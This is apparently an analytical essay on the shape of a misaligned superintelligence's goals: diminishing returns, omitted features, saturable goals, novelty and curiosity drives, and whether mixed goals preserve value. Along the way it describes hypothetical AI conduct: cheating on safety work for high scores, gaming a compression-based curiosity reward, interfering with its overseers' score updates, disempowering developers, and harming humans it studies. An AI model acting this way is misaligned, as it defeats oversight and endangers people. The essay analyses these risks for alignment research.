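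A bargain among the drives would lead to nearly the same allocation as adding up the scores. If 200 drives agreed to split the billion galaxies equally, each would get five million. The 199 saturable drives have a use for only one galaxy each, so they would lose nothing by trading the rest for something they did want, such as better protection for the galaxy they kept. The unsaturable drive would be the only one with any use for the galaxies they offered, so it would end up with nearly all of them.

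### Diminishing returns

Goals can also have diminishing returns without ever being satisfied. One common way to represent this is with a logarithm:

U = w<sub>1</sub> ln r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ln r<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>200</sub> ln r<sub>200</sub>

Here each doubling of a goal's resources adds the same number of points. A small extra amount of resources adds points at the rate w / r, so the AI does best when this ratio is equal for every goal. Each goal then gets resources in proportion to its weight, so a goal with three times the weight gets three times as much. The bargain between clocks and crystals in the section on self-revision follows the same rule, because the logarithm of x<sup>0.7</sup>(1 − x)<sup>0.3</sup> is 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1 − x).

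Under this rule, a goal's share of the energy no longer depends on how many items a unit of energy makes. The logarithm of y · r is ln y + ln r, so a goal's yield y adds a fixed number of points however the AI divides its resources. If the paperclips, clocks and staples had equal weights, each would get a third of the energy.

A logarithm is a strong form of diminishing returns. We can represent weaker forms with a power:

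U = w<sub>1</sub> r<sub>1</sub><sup>a</sup> + w<sub>2</sub> r<sub>2</sub><sup>a</sup> + … + w<sub>200</sub> r<sub>200</sub><sup>a</sup>

The exponent a is between 0 and 1, and returns diminish more slowly as it approaches 1. Making the last unit equally valuable everywhere now gives each goal a share proportional to

w<sup>1 / (1 − a)</sup>

At a = 0.5, the weight is squared, so a goal with 10 per cent more weight than another gets 1.21 times as much. At a = 0.9, the weight is raised to the tenth power, and the same goal gets 2.6 times as much. The next table shows the share of the universe one goal would get if it had slightly or much more weight than each of 199 equally weighted goals.

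| Returns | Share with 10% more weight | Share with twice the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| a = 0.5 | 0.60% | 2.0% |
| a = 0.9 | 1.3% | 84% |
| a = 0.99 | 99% | Almost everything |
| a = 1 (no diminishing returns) | Everything | Everything |

So diminishing returns preserve a mixture only if they are fairly strong. At a = 0.9, a goal's second galaxy adds about 87 per cent as many points as its first. If one goal then has twice the weight of each of the others, the other 199 goals get only 16 per cent of the galaxies between them.

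The goals' returns also need to diminish at similar rates. Suppose one goal scores r<sup>0.5</sup> and another r<sup>0.9</sup>, with equal weights. With one galaxy each, they score the same. With a billion galaxies to divide, the AI would give the first goal about 20 and the second all the rest. The larger the universe, the larger the share that goes to the goal with the slowest diminishing returns, and the less the result depends on which goals the AI cares about most when resources are scarce, so an AI's behaviour on Earth is a poor guide to its plans for the galaxies.

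Even if the goals get roughly equal shares of resources, each share goes to that goal's best pattern. An AI that values its total number of clocks logarithmically still has no reason to make any clock different from the best one. With 200 goals, we would therefore get about 200 patterns. If the reachable galaxies contain a hundred billion stars each, every pattern would use the resources of about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> stars. This universe would be far more varied than one full of paperclips, but nearly everything in it would be a copy of one of those 200 patterns.

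### Patterns that serve several goals

The examples above assume that each object serves only one goal, but an AI would often do better by making objects that serve several. Suppose that a clock scores 1,000 points, a crystal scores 1,010, and each uses one unit of energy. A clock with a case made of that crystal might use 1.5 units and score as both, for 2,010 points. That is 1,340 points per unit, so the AI would make only crystal clocks. An AI with 200 wants would have many more combinations to try, such as storing elegant code in symmetrical crystals. The winning pattern could be complicated, but the AI would still make it again and again.

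An AI has to combine its goals when meeting one depends on meeting another. It might value a clock only if it stands in a garden, and a garden only if a stream runs through it. The smallest unit containing a clock it values would then include all three. If all 200 wants depended on one another like this, the smallest unit it values might be an intricate object the size of a city or a planet. Even if each unit took up a whole star system, a billion galaxies would have room for about 10<sup>20</sup> copies.

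The general reason for the repetition does not depend on how complicated the goals are. Imagine dividing the universe into n regions with the same resources, and suppose that the AI's score is a sum over the regions:

U = f(region 1) + f(region 2) + … + f(region n)

The function f can be as complicated as we like, and could include all 200 wants, with any interactions between them and diminishing returns on each. But if some way of filling a region gives the highest value of f, it does so in every region, so the AI can reach its highest score by filling them all that way. If f has diminishing returns on clocks and crystals, each region will contain both, in the same proportions as every other region.

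Ties are an exception. If the colour of a clock doesn't affect the score, the AI could make clocks in different colours, though it would probably find it easier to make them all alike. The argument is also weaker when the value of a region depends on its neighbours. Mathematicians have found small sets of tiles that can cover an infinite floor only in arrangements that never repeat exactly. If the score depended on how neighbouring regions fit together, the best arrangement might also never repeat exactly. But in the best-known example, the Penrose tilings, every small patch that appears anywhere appears infinitely often, so there is little variety at small scales.

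To avoid repetition more thoroughly, an AI would need a goal about the whole arrangement at once, or a goal that rewards difference as such. The logarithmic goals don't qualify, because they count the total number of clocks whether or not the clocks differ. An AI that valued the entire universe as a single work of art would have the first kind of goal, since what it wanted in one galaxy could depend on what it had put in all the others. An AI that scored a point for every new kind of object and nothing for a duplicate would have the second kind, but it might satisfy that goal with little effort. A chain of 100 links, with 20 possible types for each link, can take more than 10<sup>130</sup> forms, so the AI could fill the universe with short random chains and almost never make the same one twice. Whether an AI would have either kind of goal, and what sort of variety it would reward, is a separate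 question.

### Things outside the score

An AI with 200 goals still leaves out almost everything that other beings might care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simple model of this problem, in which a person always wants more of each of L features of the world, but a robot's score covers only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can't increase one without reducing another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

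The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every feature outside its score will be at its lowest value. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its score. That would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

This result holds for any continuous score that always rises when a feature it covers increases, so diminishing returns don't protect the features it leaves out. An AI with 200 logarithmic goals would spread its resources widely among them and still take everything it could use from a 201st thing that none of them covered. Adding goals protects a thing only if they cover it. The theorem doesn't apply to a score in which every goal can be completely satisfied, because that score eventually stops rising and the robot then has no reason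 to take more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designer puts only those two in the system's score.

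Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system begins with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As it shifts attention towards the two features in its score, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. As it keeps shifting, the total falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0. In the paper's own version of the example, the result was eventually a loss whichever two features the designer included.

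The second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of the person's utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When this holds, and some omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete score will eventually bring the person's utility below any given level. The condition holds, for example, when each further increase in a feature adds less utility relative to the resources it uses, provided that the features contribute separately to utility and resource use. So diminishing returns in the AI's goals spread resources around, while diminishing returns in ours make it more harmful to us when an AI concentrates on a few things and neglects the others.

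The model assumes that everything the person cares about uses the same resources as the features in the score, so it can't represent good things that the AI would produce as a side effect. It also assumes that the robot's score consists of things the person wants, which is optimistic for an AI whose 200 wants might include none of them. The argument for the first theorem also works for wants we don't share, as long as they compete with ours for resources.

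Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that raising the score helps the person if the robot keeps every omitted feature at its starting value and the score otherwise agrees with the person's utility. The person can also update the score regularly, each time including the features that matter most at that moment. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. A misaligned superintelligence would be least likely to meet the last condition.

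### Which kinds of goal training would produce

Whether a universe ends up with one pattern, 200 or some natural wilderness therefore depends on the shape of an AI's goals. Yudkowsky expects at least one of them to be unsaturable. His reason, given in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, is that a utility function covering the AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it in space, time and effort. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A version that gave pawns away once it was certain to win would be possible, but no simpler to build. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the book's supplement, treats the example of satisfied and unsatisfied wants as a simplification of a deeper point. It argues that planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable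 than planning that pushes a little and also avoids building anything that would push harder.

This fits Ngo's claim that additive, broadly scoped goals are the simplest, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows what counts as simple for a trained network. Stockfish's programmers gave it a search through possible games with winning as the target, but drives that come from training may start out limited, because they are active only in situations like those in which they earned reward. Extending such a drive to the whole universe would be the extra step.

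Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might not stay lazy. For a very lazy person who could build energetic genies, building them might be the laziest option. Likewise, an AI that wanted only a good enough result could get one by building a successor that pursued the best possible result. A limited goal therefore doesn't by itself rule out an unlimited successor, but the AI wouldn't necessarily build one. There are other ways to get a good enough result, and an AI that also cared about side effects would have reason to choose one of them.

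Training may not settle whether an AI's goals are saturable, because most training tasks come to an end. A programming exercise usually has a fixed set of tests, and once the code passes them all, there is nothing more to gain. An AI could learn from this to want the current task finished, which is a saturable goal. It could also learn to want finished tasks in general, and then another task would always be worth having. As long as the AI gets one task at a time, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward, just as reaching the coin and running right did in CoinRun.

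This also affects the claim in *Can the AI be satisfied* that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them can't be satisfied. The claim is clearly right if each of 200 goals has an independent chance of being unsaturable. But goals that come from the same training may be alike in this respect. If every training task had a budget and an end, all 200 might be saturable for the same reason, and having 200 goals would then be hardly more dangerous than having one. Some other feature of the training could instead make most of them unsaturable.

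Some researchers have planned for the saturable case. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but wants high scores so much that it does sloppy safety work and cheats on it. If a modest reward would satisfy that want, the developers could provide it and let the AI concentrate on the work. The essay describes present systems as somewhat like this. It also notes a problem that follows from the arithmetic above. If an AI has one want that developers can satisfy and another that only disempowering them would satisfy, meeting the first leaves the AI free to work on the second, much as people who are fundamentally opposed to a government have more time and energy to organise a rebellion when it feeds them.

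Human behavior doesn't help much in deciding between these possibilities. Most people seem content with modest lives, but Yudkowsky points out that hardly anyone has had a credible offer of the universe, so we can't infer that they wouldn't want it. We can't infer that they would, either. Most human wants formed when nobody could use more than a tiny amount of anything, and they may not be well defined for larger amounts.

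Experiments on present models face a similar difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate how a model trades some lives against others, but a rate of exchange between small amounts doesn't reveal what happens with very large ones. Consider a goal that scores

K · ln(1 + r / K)

where r is the number of galaxies and K is a million. For anything smaller than a galaxy, this is practically the same as scoring r itself, so no test on the scale of a planet could distinguish the two. Across a billion galaxies, the plain sum gives a billion points and this formula gives about seven million. An AI with 200 goals like this would spread its resources fairly widely, whereas one with 200 plain sums would choose a single pattern. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't favour either, because it requires only that the AI have some consistent score and leaves the shape of the score open.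 The AI might not have an answer itself until it had to plan on that scale, and it could then settle the matter through the same accidents of early self-examination that Yudkowsky thinks might fix its other preferences.

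## Whether an AI would want novelty

Suppose an AI wants clocks, but each further copy of a design scores only 90 per cent as much as the copy before it. The eighth copy of its favourite clock then scores less than half as much as the first, so the AI does better to build a different clock that it likes half as much. Even endless copies of one design would together score only ten times as much as the first. An AI that scored things this way would keep changing what it made, however many galaxies it had.

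A taste for novelty, or a dislike of repetition, differs from the AI's other wants because it changes the score of every pattern. Adding a want for bells to a list of 200 wants only adds one more candidate for the winning pattern. People dislike repetition too, and call the feeling boredom. Many expect any intelligent machine to share it, because a mind that never tried anything new would never learn.

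### What counts as repetition

In January 2009 Yudkowsky published an essay in praise of boredom, which he ranked with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities most important for the future to keep. He thought boredom was much more complicated than it seems. People don't want to become bored with breathing or learning from evidence, though both repeat constantly, but they do want to become bored with replaying one level of Super Mario Brothers. Changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make it a new level.

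Yudkowsky explained the pattern with an imaginary conscious chess program. Each game looks different to it, so it is content. Then it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine evaluating positions and sorting moves, game after game. Both descriptions of its life are true, but it would be bored only under the second. He suggested that people do well not to demand novelty at the lowest level, such as cell division, or the highest, such as thinking itself, and to look for it in between. An activity there counts as new if you can still learn something from it.

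An AI could dislike repetition and still fill the universe with what people would call the same thing. If it had a stricter test than ours for whether two things are the same, it could play one video game level forever, changing the shade of a pixel each time. In the clock example, a serial number on each clock might restore the full score.

Commenters on the essay doubted that even people all share a taste for novelty to the same degree. Some people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, or to play Mario Kart thousands of times. Someone replied that a familiar game against friends is different each time. An AI that learned boredom from human writing would encounter many versions of it.

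### The work that curiosity does

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence must investigate things. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* they argue that it need not enjoy doing so, because a calculation can do the same work. The calculation estimates the value of information, which in its basic form is

value of information = (average result if you learn the answer before choosing) − (best average result if you choose now)

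Suppose an AI can mine one of two hills. Hill A yields 100 tons of metal for certain, and hill B is equally likely to yield 180 tons or none. Without more information the AI should mine A, because B averages only 90 tons. If it surveys B first, it will get 180 tons from B half the time and 100 tons from A the other half, for an average of 140. The survey therefore adds 40 tons on average, and the AI should do it if it uses up less than 40 tons of metal. If B's better result were 90 tons, the survey would add nothing, since the AI would mine A regardless of the result.

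Humans are also curious about things that aren't useful to them. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, an online essay on truth as a goal, says that the most common reason to want truths is that they improve predictions, and contrasts this with a child who loves dinosaurs. The child would keep reading about them even if nothing depended on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could calculate whether to dig up an odd-looking patch of earth, even without being able to list the benefits beforehand. They say our instinct about odd patches is itself a summary of past cases, and an AI could keep the summary without the instinct. If one odd patch in a thousand has yielded 5,000 units of energy, and digging uses one unit, then digging returns five units on average and the AI should dig. It could also revise these figures as it learned, whereas evolution revises instincts very slowly. Human curiosity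 is an unreliable guide to good explanations. For most of history people found an angry thunder god a satisfying explanation of lightning, and students now are often bored by the mathematics that actually explains it.

On this view, asking the AI to enjoy discovery is like offering people a drug that makes them enjoy opening car doors. People open car doors to get somewhere, and the drug would not help them get there.

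### Exploration and exploitation

Boredom also keeps an animal from settling too early on the best thing it has found so far. Decision theorists describe this problem using a row of levers that pay out at different rates and a player who doesn't have time to try them all. Pulling an untested lever is exploration, and pulling the best one found so far is exploitation. A good player explores at first and then exploits until time runs out.

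Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake-loving superintelligence is a player of this kind. It can't work out the tastiest recipe in advance, so it might spend a million years and one of its billion galaxies testing every plausible cheesecake without repeating any. Once the expected improvement from another recipe became negligible, it would switch permanently to the best one it had found. It would know that a human would find the repetition tedious, but it wouldn't care.

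A small model shows why so little of the universe goes on testing. Suppose the quality of a recipe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the AI can make N cheesecakes in all. It tries n different recipes and then repeats the best, whose quality will average n / (n + 1). The total is highest when

n ≈ √(2N)

With a million cheesecakes, the AI should test about 1,400 recipes, or 0.14 per cent of the total. With a trillion, it should test about 1.4 million, or 0.00014 per cent. The proportion of the universe that contains anything new therefore shrinks as the universe gets larger.

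In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, an online thread about a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky, one commenter objected that efficient searchers do show boredom as long as most of their search space remains unexplored. Another asked whether that was like saying that efficient machines feel hunger whenever they need fuel. The second commenter is right that a searcher need not feel bored, but the first has a point that it can act bored, because the cheesecake AI stops exploring only when it runs out of much better cheesecakes to find.

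The result depends on how quality is distributed. If every tenfold increase in testing improved the best recipe by the same amount, with no upper limit, an AI with 10<sup>18</sup> cheesecakes to make should use about 2.6 per cent of them to test new recipes. In the model with a limit, it would use about a billionth. The quality of an object of fixed size must have some limit, since its atoms can form only a finite number of arrangements, though there may be far too many to try. A clever AI would also predict most of the results without baking, which would leave less variety in the world than the model implies.

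### Machinery for escaping loops

The best argument that AIs would get bored anyway is based on how present systems fail. John David Pressman, who has built language-model agents, made it in 2025. When a language model repeats a word, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and it can get stuck producing the same word endlessly. An agent can get stuck repeating a failed action in the same way. Pressman concludes that any agent that works for long periods will need something that detects repetition and breaks it.

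He suggests that human boredom is largely this device, working over several timescales at once, or else a drive to explore more when learning slows down. Either way, he thinks boredom is a property of the whole system, unlike a taste for fat. He is almost certain that working agents will have some version of it. Allowing for versions that people wouldn't value, he puts the chance at about 90 per cent, with a question mark after the number.

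Pressman also attributes Yudkowsky's scepticism to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which he says cannot represent someone who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. He is wrong about the theorem, which allows anything to count as an outcome. If the outcomes are whole histories, one in which summer follows winter can score higher than one in which summer follows summer, and an agent with those scores can meet all four of the theorem's conditions.

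His engineering argument is stronger, but it concerns the AI's own activity. One crude remedy for loops in language models is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has just used. The penalty is separate from the network and from any goals the network has. A more sophisticated version built into the agent would still act on what the agent thinks and does from moment to moment. The owner of a bolt factory may be easily bored and still sell a billion identical bolts, because machines make them. A superintelligence could likewise keep its own thoughts varied while simple machines built the same clock in every galaxy.

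The kind of boredom Pressman describes would protect variety in the world only if the AI cared about that variety, or if the AI's own experiences took up most of its resources. The need to avoid getting stuck doesn't imply either condition.

### Agents trained to explore

Researchers also have reason to make AIs seek out new things because AIs increasingly learn from material they produce themselves. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer parts of what it knew, an effect they called model collapse. AIs that learn from their own output therefore need some way to select the parts worth learning from.

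In their 2026 paper *Position*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that this kind of selection is the bottleneck for open-ended intelligence. A system that sets its own problems needs to recognise in advance which ones could lead to progress. They define interestingness as a rule of thumb for predicting progress from how much similar material has already yielded, and use the theory of Kolmogorov complexity to argue that such predictions can work in principle. Their definition helps Pressman's case because it makes a sense of the interesting nearly indispensable. But it also makes that sense a means to progress, so an AI that predicted progress well would find nothing interesting once it had learned all it could use.

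Some AI systems seek novelty because they are instructed to. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, asks a language model to propose its next task and tells the model to aim to discover as many different things as possible. Others learn to seek it through reward. In Absolute Zero, a training method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, one model both invents reasoning problems and solves them. Its reward for inventing a problem rises with the share of its own attempts that fail, but is zero if they all fail. This pushes the model towards problems at the edge of its ability, which get harder as it improves. The model might also learn to pad its problems with pointless complications, since those cause failures too.

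Developers can reward exploration directly or set up training so that exploring leads to higher reward later. An exploration bonus gives extra reward for trying something the system has seldom tried. Meta-reinforcement learning usually scores an agent over a series of attempts at the same task, so what it learns early raises its later scores. *‘RL exploration’ directory*, a reading list kept by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes 2025 papers on both methods for language models.

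How training encourages exploration could affect an AI's final goals. A novelty bonus rewards new things whether or not they prove useful, so a drive towards novelty would fit the training perfectly. Scoring an agent over a series of attempts instead rewards it for exploring exactly as much as is useful, as a value-of-information calculation would recommend. Even then, the agent that went on collecting useless keys shows that training can make an agent keep pursuing a means after it stops helping.

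### Wanted for itself

People are the clearest example of a means becoming an end. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that seeking information is so important to learning that people may have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or during individual development. Activities that yield no information may have become unpleasant for the same reason. The possibility that this happens during development is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will want novelty, because it would not require millions of years of natural selection.

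Yudkowsky and Soares write that language models may get some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for trying things at random might acquire instincts about exploring. They expect such instincts to differ from human curiosity, and they think the AI might well replace them with a more efficient calculation. Human curiosity makes people waste time on puzzle games, and an AI would have reason to avoid such waste.

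But the reason applies only if the AI regards its curiosity as a tool. Boredom evolved to make our ancestors explore, but hardly anyone who learns this wants to be rid of it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that we now explore for the sake of exploring. An AI that wanted new things for their own sake would judge any replacement for its curiosity by how many new things it led to, and would refuse it, just as Häggström's paperclip maximizer refuses to give up paperclips.

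Whether an AI would keep its curiosity on reflection therefore depends on how it regards that curiosity, which its behaviour may not reveal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* separates the impulse to investigate from people's attitudes towards it, such as enjoying it and admiring it in others, even in a raccoon with a sealed container. Training could instil the impulse without the attitudes. An AI like that might investigate strange noises for years and then, when it could edit itself, delete the habit as a clumsy approximation of calculating when investigation is useful. If motives come largely from human writing, as Marks and colleagues think, the attitudes would more likely come with the impulse, since people who write about curiosity usually approve of it.

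### Making curiosity the goal

If a taste for novelty may not arise or last by itself, developers could try to make it the AI's main goal. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, has the most precise proposal. He argues that data become interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to compress them better. In its simplest form, the reward for a moment of learning is

r = (bits needed to store past data before learning) − (bits needed afterwards)

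Suppose an AI gets a reward for each bit it saves by learning to compress its data better. It stores a film of a swinging pendulum in 400,000 bits, then discovers the law that the pendulum obeys and can store the film in 100,000, for a reward of 300,000. Further films of the same pendulum bring almost no reward, so the AI moves on. Pure noise brings none, because it can't be compressed. Schmidhuber thinks this drive accounts for infants' play, science, music and jokes.

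Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, adds a separate learner that chooses actions to earn more of this reward in future. If red boxes keep containing new patterns that are easy to learn, the agent learns to open red boxes it has never seen. It gets bored in roughly Yudkowsky's sense, because it is satisfied only by what it can still learn.

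Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). At the end of the talk, Yudkowsky proposed an easier way for the AI to earn the reward. It could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and later reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros. Without the key, the result looks like noise, and the AI needs about a million bits to store it. With the key, it needs to store only "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which might take a few hundred bits. Each device therefore gives a reward of nearly a million bits, and the AI can then start again with a new key. The laws of physics may be few, and an AI that had learned them would get much less reward from a forest or a symphony, so its universe would consist of devices that differ only in their keys.

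A defender of the theory could exclude data that the AI arranged for itself. That would rule out this device, but also the AI's own experiments and works of art, which the theory was meant to encourage. Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that every measure of novelty has a loophole this bad, but he found this one in a question session, after Schmidhuber had thought about the idea for years.

Elon Musk proposed the best-known version of the plan in July 2023, soon after founding xAI. He wanted to make an AI "maximally curious" and said that this would be good for people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His short answer was that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly.

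Alexander allows that people might interest the AI more than moon rocks do, but says they might be most interesting when they suffer, or the AI might have half of them flourish and keep the other half as a control group. It would also learn what it wanted to know about them and move on, as scientists who build a colony of contented rats eventually go back to other experiments. And it could study people without keeping them, by scanning everyone, vaporising the originals and running simulations, most of them too crude to resemble a person closely. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI that cares above all about truth. They write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of If Anyone Builds It, that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

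Alexander also objects that nobody could reliably produce the curiosity Musk has in mind. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI whenever it acted curious, and it explored the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children because children would complicate what it is trying to learn. If it judged how interesting things are by a mathematical measure of complexity, it might find random noise more interesting than people.

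## Whether a mix of goals leaves more value

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence has 200 final goals, keeps all of them when it revises itself, and divides the reachable universe among them. Its makers intended none of these goals, but one might happen to call for something worthwhile, such as music and minds that enjoy it. The universe would then be better than one full of paperclips, even if the other 199 goals were as pointless as making paperclips.

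The value of a future can be judged by broader standards than ordinary human ones. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about minds of every kind, including minds with values nothing like ours. Even by that standard, they expect a superintelligence built on the present course to produce a terrible future. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in his reply to Ngo that an AI's squiggles could be as big and complicated as giant mechanical clocks, and someone with a very broad-minded idea of value would still find none in them. Ngo objected that clocks are not very complicated, but Yudkowsky was using them only as an example. If one kind of giant clock has no value, then 200 kinds have none either, so a mix of goals can leave more value only if some of the goals are of the right sort.

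### More goals, more chances

The simplest reason to prefer a mix of goals is that it is more likely than a single goal to include a good one, but this does not by itself raise the average share of resources that goes to something valuable. Suppose, as in the first section's invented example, that an AI has 200 drives, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of aiming at something valuable. At least one will do so about 87 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for a single goal. But on average only two of the 200 will, and if all the drives share resources equally, those two control 1 per cent. An AI with a single goal devotes everything to something valuable 1 per cent of the time and nothing the rest of the time, so its average is also 1 per cent.

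Whether the mix is better therefore depends on how value grows with resources. The next table shows the average value of the AI's universe as a percentage of its value if every drive aimed at something valuable.

| How value depends on the share of resources well spent | One goal | 200 goals with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 1% | 1% |
| As the square root of the share | 1% | 9% |
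| One drive's share is enough for full value | 1% | 87% |
| No value unless the share is at least half | 1% | Practically 0% |

The mix does better only if the first slice of the universe counts for more than later slices. That is easy to believe when the slices are so large. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of galaxies our civilisation could ever affect at 20 billion. One drive's share would be 100 million. Someone who thinks 100 million flourishing galaxies would be nearly as good as 20 billion should much prefer the mix, but there is no reason to prefer either option if each galaxy of happy people matters as much as the last.

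Even in the most favourable row, having 200 goals raises the chance of success by a factor of at most 200, so anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the odds would still think success unlikely.

The argument also assumes that each goal gets an equal share of resources. An AI that adds up its scores gives everything to whichever goal raises the total most per unit of resources, as explained earlier, so the chance that the result is valuable is again 1 per cent. If 199 goals need only a galaxy each and the last takes the rest, about two of those 199 galaxies will go to something valuable on average, and whether all the other galaxies do depends on the last goal.

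The drives may also not be independent. Training a model on bad code changed its whole character, and if an AI's 200 drives all come from one character, they may all be good or all be bad. The number of goals could also be correlated with their quality. Suppose many-goal AIs get their drives from human writing and each drive has a 10 per cent chance of being good, while single-goal AIs get their goal from narrow training and it has a 1 per cent chance. The average share well spent would then be ten times larger for the many-goal AIs. But the improvement would come from the human writing, because a single goal from the same source would also have a 10 per cent chance.

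### Value that needs several things at once

In these calculations, a drive either aims at something valuable or doesn't. Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile" that value needs several ingredients together. He wanted a future in which sentient beings learn, discover things and choose freely. Their experiences would be enjoyable, wouldn't repeat endlessly, and would amount to more than a series of pleasant feelings.

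The Alignment Forum's entry on *complexity of value* defines the fragility of value as the claim that losing even a small part of our values could lead to results most of us would find unacceptable. It compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. An AI with all our values except novelty, for instance, might fill the future with people replaying one perfect experience forever.

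Human value can be fragile without every human value being necessary. Another entry on *complexity of value* quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship and a fair distribution of goods. A good future could presumably lack some of these. Yudkowsky thought that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value, but that we might still want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only those three of our values (*In Praise of Boredom*).

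Evolution might make such aliens fairly common. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* argued that evolution works only on creatures that can be destroyed, so every naturally evolved species must have come to value protecting itself, but accepted that a designed creature could still have paperclip values. Even so, an alien could value protecting itself and have little sympathy for others.

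Suppose value does need several ingredients, say five, and each drive has an independent 40 per cent chance of including any one of them. The chance that a drive includes all five is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 per cent, the same figure as in the first calculation. Among 200 drives, about 80 would include consciousness, and about as many would include novelty or any other single ingredient, but only about two would include everything. One region of the universe might contain conscious minds that repeat a single thought forever, while another might contain endless new stories with no one to read them. Every ingredient would exist in enormous quantities, but the ingredients would rarely occur together in a life worth living.

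An AI might still combine the ingredients, because making objects that serve several goals at once saves resources. But it would look for the combination that satisfies its goals with the fewest resources. If it wanted both minds and new sentences, it could attach a random sentence generator to the smallest thing that counts as a mind. It would save resources by leaving out the connection between the mind and the sentences, which is what people value.

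Whether a larger set of goals would do less damage than a single simple one depends on what the goals measure. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), reducing complex requirements to a simple measure, such as a count of smiles, inevitably leaves out a vast number of unstated constraints. Two hundred measures would leave out fewer if each captured a different part of what people want. If the 200 had nothing to do with people, they would leave out as much as a single measure does, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies.

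Some people reject the claim that value is fragile. One reader of Pressman's 2025 essay (the source of the previous section's engineering argument for boredom) thought that trillions of identical beings replaying the same blissful state would be better than nothing. On that view, a drive could leave something of value with only one or two of the ingredients, and the chance of any one drive doing so would be well above 1 per cent.

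### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion about futures that people control. They suppose that humanity survives, grows very rich and avoids obvious disasters, and ask how much of the possible value it would achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They argue that mostly-great futures are a narrow target, because value behaves like a product of separate factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity.

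Their toy model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A future with four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.1 scores less than 0.07, although its factors average 0.74. Their examples of futures that could fall far short include one of happy, free clones and one of many kinds of happy engineered drones. They compare these to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression.

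This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's, since a low factor reduces the total proportionally but need not bring it close to zero. It counts against the many-chances argument in the same way, because a high score on happiness in one galaxy doesn't make up for a low score in another.

It also makes the advantage of human control look smaller. If an average human future scores 0.03, an AI that spent 1 per cent of the universe on the very best things would do a third as well, leaving aside the people it killed. But a drive toward something valuable would rarely be a drive toward the best thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few ways of using resources to be far more valuable than almost all the rest. They mention a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. An AI with a drive to create conscious minds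 could therefore satisfy it completely and still produce a tiny fraction of the value possible with the same galaxies.

A contributor to *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* cautioned, however, that a future with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve no more than that.

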